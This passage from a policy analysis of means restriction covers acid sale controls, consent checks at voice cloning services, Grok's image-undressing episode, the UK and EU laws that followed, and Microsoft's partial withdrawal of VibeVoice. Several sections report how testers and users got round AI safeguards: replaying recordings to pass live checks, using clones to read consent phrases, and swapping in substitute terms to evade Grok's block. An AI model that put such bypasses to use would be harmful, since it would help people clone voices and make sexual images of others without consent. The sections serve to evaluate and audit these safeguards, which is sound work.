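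The official count also doesn't measure how many shops follow the rules. If most of them sell acid without asking for identification, a steady number of attacks would show that enforcement failed, not that the checks are useless. Later figures will be even harder to interpret because India adopted a new criminal code in 2023. *Reclaiming Life* (2025), a National Commission for Women booklet for survivors, presents that code as guaranteeing strict punishment.

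### Cambodia's move to battery acid

Cambodia provides the clearest sign that controlling acid changed what attackers used. In one case from before the country's 2012 acid law, a woman bought a liter from a gold merchant for 25 cents and threw it on her lover's wife and newborn baby. Eisenbruch (2025), in *Romantic Jealousy, Intimate Partner Violence, and Envy*, describes this and 87 other attacks, drawing on fieldwork that began in 1998. Eisenbruch reports that after the law, the strongest acid, known locally as "number 1", became harder to get, and attackers were more likely to use "number 2", or battery acid.

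If battery acid does less damage than concentrated acid, the law could have reduced harm even if every attacker switched to it, much as switching to less toxic pesticides saved lives in Sri Lanka. Battery acid is diluted sulfuric acid, so it will often cause shallower burns. But it can still blind and disfigure people, and Eisenbruch did not compare the injuries.

Measuring the difference would be harder than with pesticides. Acid rarely kills, so researchers can't rely on case fatality to estimate h, the relative harm of the substitute. They would need to compare the depth of burns, loss of sight, the number of operations and the effects on survivors' lives. Some of that harm depends on what happens after the attack. *Acid attacks in North East England* (Wilson and Figueiredo, 2026) found that good care helped survivors rebuild their lives, while poor support traumatized some of them again.

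Whether attacks also became less frequent in Cambodia is disputed. Eisenbruch doubts a claim that they fell by 80% after the law, because local news and charities that care for survivors continued to report attacks. The fieldwork can't provide a rate, because the researchers found informants through personal contacts instead of taking a representative sample. A Cambodian charity counted only 271 victims from 1985 to June 2010, an average of fewer than 11 a year, so a few unrecorded attacks could change the percentage considerably.

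Here too, punishment changed along with supply. Eisenbruch found that attackers were more likely to go to prison after 2012, but that jealousy, anger and envy remained the main motives. A shift to weaker acid is still stronger evidence of an effect from the supply controls than a fall in total attacks. Harsher sentences or a publicity campaign might persuade someone not to attack, but neither would give an attacker much reason to choose battery acid over something stronger.

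### Britain's Offensive Weapons Act

Britain's Offensive Weapons Act 2019 made it an offense to sell certain corrosive products to anyone under 18, or to deliver them to a home after an online sale. It also made it an offense to carry a corrosive substance in public without a good reason. These provisions took effect in England and Wales in April 2022. As in the other countries, the law both limited supply and created a new way to punish people.

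Police recorded 454 physical attacks with corrosives in 2023 and 498 in 2024. Acid Survivors Trust International requested the figures from police forces, and The Independent published them in *Acid attacks skyrocket by 10% as campaigners warn of rise in violence*. The rise doesn't show that the Act failed, because both years came after it took effect. Attacks might have risen more without it, and victims or police may have become more likely to report them.

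According to Newsio's *Acid attacks rise in UK* (2025), attacks fell by 78% in London between 2023 and 2024 but rose in Northumbria, in the north-east of England. The published percentages imply a fall from about 73 to 16 in London and a rise from about 82 to 120 in Northumbria. The same Act applied in both places, so it can't explain the difference. London and Northumbria are hundreds of kilometers apart, so offenders are unlikely to have moved from one to the other. Local disputes, policing or changes in how police record attacks are better explanations.

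Figures for 2025 are available from individual forces, but the numbers are small. Dorset Police recorded 4 attacks in 2019, 10 in 2023, 6 in 2024 and 2 in part of 2025. The Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI, 2025) recorded 4 victims in 2019, 12 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and none in the first eight months of 2025. A single group of offenders could account for changes of this size.

Comparisons between countries are no more reliable. Britain recorded about seven attacks per million people in 2024, compared with about 0.14 per million in India in 2022. Differences in recording may explain much of that gap. British police also count robberies in which the offender throws a corrosive substance to incapacitate the victim, and women make up only a third of British victims, compared with 77% in the Bangladeshi district study. An age limit on sales may stop some teenagers from carrying acid for robbery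 or fights, but an adult who wants to disfigure a former partner can still buy a corrosive product in a shop.

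## Commercial voice cloning services and their consent checks

A company that hosts a voice cloning model handles every use of it, so it keeps the control that a shop selling acid loses once the buyer leaves. Many companies use little of that control.

### What a hosted service can control

A company can intervene at five points between a customer signing up and a listener hearing the cloned voice.

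1. **The account.** The company can accept any email address, or it can ask for a payment card, proof of identity or a business reason for cloning.
2. **The voice.** When the customer supplies a sample, the company can check whether the speaker agreed and whether the voice is on a list of people it refuses to clone.
3. **The text.** A filter can reject phrases that scammers often use.
4. **The record.** The company can log who cloned each voice and what they made it say.
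5. **The output.** The company can embed a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies the audio as its own, and offer a tool that detects it.

Checks on accounts, voices and text can stop a clone before anyone hears it. Logs and watermarks mostly help investigators afterwards. A log identifies only the account, which won't reveal who the customer is if they signed up with a throwaway email address.

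Scams are hard to catch with text filters because many of the lines they use are ordinary sentences. A grandchild's plea for help after a car accident could also come from an audiobook. Some tools also convert a caller's speech into another voice live, so the company would have to transcribe the call before it could filter anything.

### How the checks compare

| Check | What it establishes | How a fraudster could get round it |
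|---|---|---|
| Ticked consent box | Only that the customer claims to have permission | Tick the box anyway |
| Live recording | That the sound came through a microphone | Play a recording into the microphone |
| Spoken consent phrase, matched to the sample | That the same voice gave consent and supplied the sample | Clone the voice elsewhere and make the clone read the phrase |
| Payment card | That the customer can pay, which also leaves a trail | Use a stolen card |
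| Vetting of customers | That the customer is a known organization | Misuse a vetted customer's account |
| Blocklist of public figures | That the voice does not closely resemble a listed person | Imitate somebody who is not on the list |

Requiring a spoken phrase is the strongest of the consent checks, but its strength depends partly on other companies' checks. A fraudster who gets a good clone from a service with weak checks can use it to speak the phrase at a stricter service, unless the stricter service also detects synthetic speech. A blocklist is useful against political fakes and false celebrity endorsements, but it doesn't protect people whose voices are cloned for family emergency scams, because nobody would think to list them.

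Stricter consent checks can also exclude people who benefit from cloning. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI described a young patient who lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor. Her doctors restored her voice using a video she had recorded for a school project. A patient like her might be unable to read a consent phrase aloud, or might no longer sound enough like the old recording to pass a voice match. To serve such patients, a company needs another way to confirm consent, such as through a hospital.

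### Consumer Reports' test of six products

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published the best-known comparison of these consent checks in March 2025. Its director of technology policy described the method to a Senate subcommittee two months later (Brookman 2025, *Statement of Justin Brookman*). The researchers chose six companies that offered free or cheap cloning and whose safeguards varied, then tried to clone a colleague's voice with each service from publicly available audio. They also read the companies' privacy policies and sent them questions, which some did not answer, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*.

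The table combines Brookman's account with prices and further details from NBC Miami.

| Product | Check on the speaker's consent | Result | Name or email enough for an account? | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box | Cloned easily | No | $5 |
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar | Cloned easily | Yes | Free |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar | Cloned easily | Yes | Free |
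| Lovo | Ticked box or similar | Cloned easily | Yes | Free |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | Bypassed by playing a recording from a computer | No | $1 |
| Descript | Specific spoken consent statement | Somewhat effective barrier | Yes | Free |

Accounts of the test differ on whether four or five products failed. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* counts the four that relied on the customer's word. NBC also counts Resemble AI, whose live recording rule was a technical barrier but easy to defeat. By NBC's stricter standard, only Descript had a meaningful barrier.

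None of the six services had both a consent check that was hard to fake and records that made customers easy to trace. Descript had the best consent check but asked customers only for a name or email address. ElevenLabs took a payment but accepted customers' own statements that they had consent.

The test can't show how common weak checks are across the industry, because the researchers picked the companies for variety. It also measured how easily a tester could make a clone, not how often customers misuse one. Dupple's *The 7 Best AI Voice Cloning Tools in 2026 (Compared)* reports that, since the test, PlayHT has closed after Meta bought its team and Resemble AI has stopped selling voice generation. If so, one of the only two tested products with a technical consent check is no longer available.

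### Gated access: OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI restricted access far more tightly. In late 2022 it developed Voice Engine, a model that imitates a speaker from a 15-second sample. The model supplied the preset voices in ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not let the public use it to clone voices. In late 2023 OpenAI began testing it privately with a small group of partners, including an education company, a video translation company, a developer of tools for health workers and a hospital system.

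In March 2024 OpenAI announced that it would preview its voice cloning model but not release it widely, citing the risk of misuse, especially in an election year. Partners had to obtain explicit, informed consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. They could not build products that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used it.

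OpenAI also said that, before any wide release, services should have a way to verify that the original speaker is knowingly taking part, and a "no-go" list of prominent people. It urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities, which would reduce the harm from every cloning tool, including those that no company controls.

OpenAI has since widened access but still restricts it. According to its developer guide, custom voices made from recordings are now available to "eligible customers", who have to apply through its sales team. The speaker must read a fixed consent sentence in one of 16 languages, and OpenAI rejects the request if the voice in the sample does not match the one in the consent recording. Each organization can make at most 20 such voices. This cap could matter as much as the consent check, since a fraudster who imitates a different relative for each victim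 would soon reach it.

Because the consent sentence is fixed, someone could reuse an old recording of it. Consumer Reports recommends that each speaker read a unique script to prevent this, but someone could still use a clone made elsewhere to read the script.

OpenAI applies much looser rules to voices that customers create from a written description. Any API customer can create up to 100 of these without supplying a recording or proof of consent. OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person, but a scammer posing as a bank or tax office employee only needs to sound plausible. Restricting access to the cloning feature therefore does little to prevent scams in which the victim doesn't know the supposed caller's voice.

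Comparable tools were available elsewhere throughout this period. Someone used ElevenLabs to imitate President Biden two months before OpenAI's announcement. A year after the announcement, Consumer Reports could clone a voice at four other companies by ticking a box or making a similar declaration. In September 2025, researchers at the security company NCC Group found that even people with limited skills and money could get the tools for live voice cloning.

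For most fraudsters whom OpenAI turned away, s and h were therefore probably both close to 1. They could go elsewhere, like the two refused customers in the Sri Lankan vendor pilot. The gate probably prevented OpenAI's model from being used in many scams, but there is little reason to think it reduced the total number of scams. It could have done more if the other companies had adopted similar rules.

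### API controls: ElevenLabs and the Biden robocall

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received an automated call in a clone of Biden's voice telling them not to vote. Brookman says that a political consultant and a magician made the clone with ElevenLabs.

Within days of the first news reports, the voice security company Pindrop announced that it had identified the speech generator used to make the call. About a month later, the magician told NBC News that a Democratic operative had paid for the fake. The Federal Communications Commission fined the operative $6 million.

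This case was unusually easy to trace because thousands of people received the same recording and one of the people who made it spoke to a reporter. A scammer who phones one grandmother may leave no recording to analyze. It is also largely unclear from the public account how useful ElevenLabs' own logs would have been without outside help.

ElevenLabs now prohibits scams, cloning without consent and cloning of children's voices, and it tries to detect and block clones of particular public figures under a policy it calls "no-go voices". Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that it has also partnered with Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company. But when Consumer Reports tested the service with an employee's voice in 2025, about a year after the robocall, the only consent check was still a box to tick.

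There is no public information on how well the blocklist works. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and the video company VEED, in letters that the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published. She asked ElevenLabs how many attempts to clone blocked voices it had detected, how many it had stopped in real time and how many had succeeded. Those figures would show what share of known attempts the company blocks, but they would leave out attempts it never noticed.

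### A 2026 audit of Speechify

Even a perfect blocklist at ElevenLabs would not stop people from cloning Biden's voice with another company's service. In July 2026, the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America and law students at UCLA tested Speechify. They cloned Biden's voice from a speech and generated the message from the 2024 robocall in that voice. The Federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes this and other tests of Speechify's free and paid products.

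Speechify required only an email address to open an account. Its cloning tool prompted the speaker to read a script, but it accepted a recording of different words. Users could also skip the script by uploading an audio file and ticking a box to confirm that they had the right to use the voice. The testers entered several known scam texts, and Speechify generated audio of all of them, including a demand for a delivery fee, a boss's request for gift cards and a grandchild's plea for bail money.

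Payment was not a reliable barrier either. The cheapest plan that included cloning cost $19 a month, but the testers found that a voice cloned on that plan also worked in Speechify's free product.

The Federation sent the complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to persuade them to investigate, so its legal conclusions are allegations, but its tests are simple enough for a regulator to repeat. The tests also suggest that a law requiring companies to show customers a consent script would achieve little unless somebody verified that the software checks what the customer says in response.

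Hassan's letters cite a 2024 test by the news outlet Proof, which found that most of the eight cloning platforms it examined made little or no attempt to confirm consent. The tests from 2024, 2025 and 2026 all found weak checks, but they used different methods on different products, so they can't show whether the industry as a whole has improved.

### How much fraud involves a cloned voice

The best available figures are complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), whose report for 2025 was the first to count losses linked to AI. The totals below come from PPC Land, the investment figures from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and the last two rows from SecureWorld, a cybersecurity news site.

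| 2025 | All complaints | Linked to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Reported losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Losses to romance and confidence scams | not given | $19 million | not known |
| Losses to "distress" scams imitating a relative | not given | just over $5 million | not known |

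The $893 million covers more than voice cloning. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) explains that scammers also use AI to make false profiles, identity documents and videos. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the total, and distress scams, the type most closely associated with voice cloning, for about 0.6%.

These numbers are probably too low. Many victims never complain, and the FBI accepts that it may have undercounted the role of AI. IC3 records AI as an extra label on a complaint about another crime, so the count will miss cases where nobody realized the voice was synthetic. Hassan's letters cite research by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, who found that people are poor at detecting cloned voices. But even if the true losses from distress scams were 20 times higher, at about $100 million, they would equal only 0.5% of all losses reported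 to IC3. Cloned voices are also used in other frauds, such as false instructions from a company executive, and the FBI figures do not separate those cases.

Some complaints may wrongly attribute a scam to AI. Scammers pretended to be grandchildren in trouble long before they could clone a voice. When Consumer Reports asked people for their experiences with these scams, several were certain they had heard a particular relative. One described hearing a daughter crying hysterically before a supposed police officer took over the call. The scammers may have used a clone, but a frightened parent might also mistake a stranger's sobbing for their child's. These accounts help explain how the scams work, but they can't show how common cloning is because Consumer Reports solicited them.

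Larger figures often measure something other than losses from cloning. The Consumer Federation of America cites FTC data showing that people reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, but this includes scams that used emails, text messages and calls in an ordinary human voice. Deloitte, a consulting firm, predicted in 2024 that generative AI could enable up to $40 billion in annual US fraud losses by 2027. That is about 45 times the AI-linked losses in the FBI's 2025 report and nearly twice its total for all internet crime. Deloitte's and the FBI's figures do not cover exactly the same losses, and Deloitte's is a forecast, so it is not evidence of what cloning has already cost.

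### Hosted services, open models or no cloning at all

No published data show what share of voice fraud involves hosted services, downloadable models or no cloning. The FBI's label records a link to AI but not which tool the scammer used. Brookman told the Senate that the perpetrators in the "vast majority" of the cases he cited used commercially available tools instead of building their own. He gave no count, and his cases also included fake reviews and sexual deepfakes. The cases came largely from news reports, which may overrepresent incidents where somebody identified the tool.

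This gap matters because consent checks at hosted services can only block fraud that uses those services, much as shop screening can only prevent poisonings that begin with a purchase. Suppose that hosted services supply 60% of the clones used in fraud, and that good checks at all of them would block 90% of those uses. Then r is 0.54. If 90% of the blocked fraudsters make an equally convincing clone with a downloadable model, the checks prevent only about 5% of the harm from cloned voices. If the same 90% instead resort to calls without a clone, and those calls do half as much harm, the checks prevent about 30%.

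These inputs are all invented, because nobody has measured them. The harm done by a call without a clone is especially important. Removing the cloned voice will save little money if victims respond mainly to the panic and urgency of the call, but consent checks could save much more if many victims pay only because they recognize the voice. An experiment could compare how people respond to the same staged call with and without a familiar voice, although researchers would need to avoid causing real distress.

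There also appears to be no published study comparing misuse before and after a cloning service introduced a control. The company records that Hassan requested would help estimate how many attempts a service blocks. To learn how many blocked customers went elsewhere, investigators would have to follow them across services or match recordings of scam calls to the tools that produced the voices.

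## Grok's image editor and the laws against undressing tools

Because much of Grok's output was public, outsiders can roughly compare its misuse before and after its owner added restrictions. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X, where it replies publicly to users who call on it in a public thread. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind sexual deepfakes, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would undress women on X as early as May 2025.

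### Three million images in 11 days

On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to an Independent article that Newswav reposted. Users flooded Grok with requests to remove the clothes of women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Two organizations estimated how many such images resulted. The first column gives figures from The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), and the second gives figures from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

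| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 days | 11 days |
| All images from Grok | More than 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of women, men or children |
| Share of all images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated number | At least 1.8 million | About 3.0 million |

CCDH took a sample of 20,000 images, used AI to help classify them, and scaled the result up to the total. With a sample that large, chance error is less than one percentage point, but errors in classification could matter much more. Still, the two estimates are close where they overlap, on the number of images showing women, which CCDH put at almost two million.

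The estimate for children is rougher. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts it at 23,000, which implies that only about 100 of the sampled images showed children. Neither organization counted sexual deepfakes exactly as defined here, because an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, although few of the people shown probably did.

### What X restricted, and what still got through

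X limited the feature to paying users on January 9. Five days later, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing "such as bikinis". DW reports that this applied to all users, including subscribers. In the same statement, X said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in countries where such images are illegal. Some coverage confused the two measures. The Associated Press's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026), for example, describes the editing limit as depending on local law.

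The limits did not fully work at first. On January 15, The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports that people could still undress people in photos, and TechSpot cited reports that the block was easy to bypass. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X that day, and that removed images could still be opened at their direct web addresses.

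*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) provides the best measurement of what remained. The researchers sampled about two million public Grok conversations between February 19 and March 27. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and 50,041 still had the image available. An AI model screened those 50,041 conversations, and a person then checked the 2,643 it flagged. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05% of those screened, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had made one. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

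The share probably fell a great deal, but the 65% and 3% figures can't show by how much because the two studies counted differently. CCDH classified images regardless of what users had asked for, whereas Fontana and colleagues required both an explicit request and a matching result. They also left out 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, perhaps because X had removed the worst ones. Even if every one of those was abusive, the share would be only 5.8%.

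It is harder to say how much of the fall X caused. The novelty may have worn off, and the outcry may have deterred some people. X limited editing only five days after it began charging for access, so there was little time to measure the effect of the charge alone. In an audit cited by Fontana and colleagues, Lefkowitz argues that the charge made money from the feature without addressing the risk.

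Nine users accounted for a fifth of the remaining misuse, which comprised 1,526 cases from 839 users. X could have suspended those nine, though they might have opened new accounts. A list of blocked public figures would have been less effective, because nearly a quarter of the targets appeared to be private individuals. That figure is approximate because the AI model assigned people to the right public role only 52% of the time.

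Users may also have switched to other wording. X's statement mentioned bikinis, yet only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear, while 54.1% involved a revealing or fetish outfit. Lefkowitz's audit of 43 incidents found that people used substitute terms to get past the safeguards. Such switching would be displacement by means within a single tool, but telling how much of it the block caused would require a similar breakdown from early January.

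Displacement to other services is even less clear, as there seems to be no published measure of how many blocked users moved to a rival. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports more than 38 million visits in October 2026, or about 1.2 million a day, to leading undressing sites, which offer to remove the clothes from people in uploaded photos. Grok produced about 270,000 sexualized images a day, based on CCDH's estimate, and the sites would match that if between a fifth and a quarter of visits produced an image. But October traffic can't show whether anyone moved to these sites in January.

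### Why a tool inside a social network can add harm

Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that making a sexual deepfake used to require: finding a capable tool, obtaining a photo of the target, generating the image in private and then posting it somewhere. Grok combined these into one public reply, often to a thread that already contained the photo. The target and their followers could see the result immediately.

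Each step removed makes it easier for people with little motivation to create these images. In the crime research described earlier, people who act because an opportunity is easy are the least likely to look for another way when it is gone. A free tool that millions of people already have open will attract many such users, whereas most visitors to an undressing site went looking for one.

The formula from the first section, with invented inputs, illustrates why removing a popular tool could prevent far more harm than removing an obscure one. Suppose casual users cause 80% of the harm on a social network and 10% of them switch when the tool disappears, while determined users cause the rest and 90% of them switch. Weighted by harm, s is 0.26. If an image made elsewhere does half as much harm because fewer people see it, h is 0.5 and the offset is 13%. For an obscure site with only determined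 users and an equally harmful rival, the offset would be 90%.

Stopping an image at this stage also means that victims don't have to rely on its removal later. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit of X in which reports of nonconsensual sexual content led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints about similar content got it removed quickly. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, welcomed X's limits but complained that protection still came only after the abuse.

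A weakness in the argument is that many people may have learned from the episode that undressing software exists, and some of them could have kept using it elsewhere. If so, removing the feature would prevent less harm than never releasing it would have.

### Britain's offense and the EU ban

Britain first acted against users, by bringing into force an offense of creating a sexual deepfake of an adult or asking someone else to create one. The offense had been on the statute book since June 2025, and Digital Policy Alert gives its starting date as February 6, 2026. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* credits the Grok controversy with prompting the government to act.

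The tool offense followed on June 29. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalizes making, adapting, supplying or offering a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which seems broad enough to include model weights and adapters. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider, in all the circumstances, that the defendant made or supplied it for that use.

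That definition doesn't mention consent, which matters only in a defense that requires the accused to prove they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool without the depicted person's consent. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and company directors who consent to the offense or connive in it are also liable. A hosting site is not liable if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes the tool promptly once it finds out.

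Parliament used a different test for child abuse images. That offense covers AI models "optimised" to create them, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. The test depends on how someone has adapted the model, so it is less likely to cover a general image generator.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added undressing systems to the practices that the AI Act prohibits. It covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

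- The system is intended to produce such material.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second test also covers general chatbots such as Grok. Companies can comply through measures such as training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and images, and detecting abuse. Cooley, a law firm, points out that systems already on the market are not exempt.

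The EU ban would still have missed many of the images that caused the outcry. It excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no explicit activity, so it doesn't cover an edit that puts a colleague in an ordinary bikini. X's own rule is stricter on this point. The EU presumably excluded these pictures to protect lawful uses such as virtual clothes fitting, but much of what Grok produced in January was degrading even though it showed no nudity.

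### American laws on cloning tools

American lawmakers have mostly aimed at tools with a narrow purpose. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, makes people liable for distributing software whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. A California law that took effect in January 2026 allows lawsuits against companies that knowingly help undressing services operate.

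The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. It would hold liable both those who publish unauthorized replicas and companies whose products or services are primarily designed to make them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the "primarily designed" limit would give developers little protection, because someone could act against them with only an allegation.

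| Law | How it treats general-purpose models | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: *Crime and Policing Act 2026* | Depends on the reasonable-person test; "all reasonable steps" is a defense | Up to 3 years in prison, a fine, or both | In force since June 29, 2026 |
| EU: changes to the AI Act | Covered if the output is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Applies since December 2, 2026 |
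| Tennessee: ELVIS Act | Outside the tool rule unless cloning without permission is their primary purpose or function | Damages and court orders | In force since July 2024 |
| United States: NO FAKES Act | Largely outside the tool rule unless designed mainly for unauthorized replicas | Damages and court orders | Bill reintroduced in April 2025 |

A primary-purpose test would probably not have covered Grok, which people on X mostly use to look things up, check facts and argue. It would not cover most commercial voice cloning services either, since they also produce audiobooks and dubbing. The EU's safeguards test is more useful for these services, but the EU ban applies only to intimate and sexual material, so it does not cover scams in which a cloned voice asks for bail money.

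### The first days of the EU ban

Mantzarlis reports that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The only one that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One site is weak evidence, but this is what we would expect if the ban mainly gets companies to comply when a European authority can reach them.

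Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist. None refused the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Most of the sites' visible safeguards were boxes and pop-ups asking users to confirm consent, like the weakest checks at voice cloning services. The test can't establish that the sites broke the law, because an invented person is not identifiable. Researchers could check whether the sites break it by using photos of volunteers who had agreed to the test but had not given their consent to the site.

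It is too early to judge the ban after a few days, because regulators have had no time to investigate. Enforcement will also depend on many separate authorities. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that national market regulators enforce the ban, and that Germany's has received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI. Ireland's office is five months old, and it will matter because Google and Meta have their European headquarters there. The EU's central AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which appear to include Grok.

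### Banning tools, making providers liable or punishing users

A ban on a class of tools is suited to undressing sites, because they advertise their purpose and have few legitimate users. Provider liability is better suited to general tools like Grok, where the aim is to remove one function and leave the rest. It also puts the duty on the company that can see every request. X changed its rules within 16 days of launching the feature, before either the British tool offense or the EU ban existed, so publicity and the threat of regulation can evidently make a large company act quickly.

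Punishing users, though not a form of means restriction, reaches people whom the other two approaches miss, such as someone who runs an open model at home and needs no provider. National criminal law has to deal with these people because the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Police also have to find them. On X the request was public and attached to an account, but a picture made at home may never be discovered unless someone shares it.

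Britain now has both kinds of offense, which will complicate any evaluation, as it did with acid in Bangladesh. But the British dates are almost five months apart, so researchers with monthly counts of sexual deepfakes could look for separate changes after February and after June. X's own restrictions in January, however, came only weeks before the first date.

### Vague terms, lawful speech and foreign providers

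Critics of such laws can fairly say that developers don't know in advance what "all reasonable steps" or "reasonable and adequate" safeguards require. This matters more in Britain, where a wrong guess can mean prison and the accused has to prove the defense. The EU regulation gives some guidance by counting safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A fixed list of safeguards would be clearer, but users would soon learn to get round it, as they did with Grok's blocked terms. Published tests that a company could run before release would reduce the uncertainty and still allow the standard to change.

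Restrictions on tools can also block lawful expression, including art and images made with consent. The EU regulation describes its ban as a justified and proportionate interference with free expression. It exempts cartoonish images, artistic nudes that do not realistically depict identifiable people's intimate parts, and images of people who are not identifiable or who explicitly consent. These exemptions answer much of the objection to the law as written, but a cautious company may refuse far more than the law requires, and nobody will count the lawful images that users could not make.

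Open models raise the hardest problem of definition. Köver reports a warning from AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, that holding their developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyze research and leave the market to a few large companies. The EU holds anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, responsible for the result as a new system. But many tools need no modification to undress people. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a watchdog found seven of nine leading image tools on the model-sharing site Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. That outcome seems foreseeable and reproducible, so the original developers may be liable unless regulators accept weaker safeguards for open releases.

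The objection about foreign providers is the strongest. Britain's offense covers acts committed abroad by UK nationals, by companies and associations formed under UK law, and by UK residents if the act is also a crime where they did it. It largely doesn't reach foreign operators who live and work elsewhere. The AI Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever it is based, but a fine has little effect on an anonymous operator with no assets in Europe. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Targeted and Ignored* that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strongest duties for platforms apply only to the largest ones.

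Shultz and colleagues propose placing duties on the companies that these sites depend on, including app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars. Mantzarlis found that the undressing sites still rely on Google and on Cloudflare, which helps deliver and protect websites. The European Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of undressing tools. Such pressure could make the sites harder to find and less profitable even if regulators can't reach their operators. It would have less effect on the models behind the sites. At least two sites said they sent users' photos to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a new site could use the same model files.

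## Withdrawing open models: VibeVoice and the Civitai ban

A company can take down a model it has published, but it can't delete the copies other people have made. In 2025 Microsoft withdrew part of its speech model VibeVoice, and the model-sharing site Civitai banned thousands of image models of real people. In both cases the files were already circulating.

### Microsoft's eleven-day release

Microsoft released VibeVoice on August 25, 2025. According to the *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025), the model can turn a script into up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. It uses a recording of each speaker as a guide to their voice. Microsoft published the code and the weights.

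The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model* reports that each audio file VibeVoice generated carried an audible notice and a hidden watermark. The terms limited the model to research and prohibited impersonation, disinformation and live deepfakes, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio*. But *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer has practically no way to enforce such terms once users have the weights.

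On September 5, Microsoft removed the code. It wrote on its project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but didn't say what those uses were or how many it had found. An earlier version of the notice, which Microsoft (2025) still displayed in December, described the code as disabled until the company was confident about restoring it. The current notice describes the code as removed.

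Microsoft withdrew only part of VibeVoice. The table shows the status of each part in 2026, based on the project page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* download page and its *VibeVoice-TTS* documentation.

| Part | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original speech generation code | Removed from Microsoft's page |
| Smaller model (up to 90 minutes of speech) | Official weights still downloadable in August; online demo disabled |
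| Larger model (up to 45 minutes of speech) | Official weights disabled |
| Real-time model, released December 2025 | Available, with preset voices only |

Weights are useless without code to run them, but other people had copied the original code and kept it online. People can therefore still clone voices with VibeVoice by running the official weights with the copied code.

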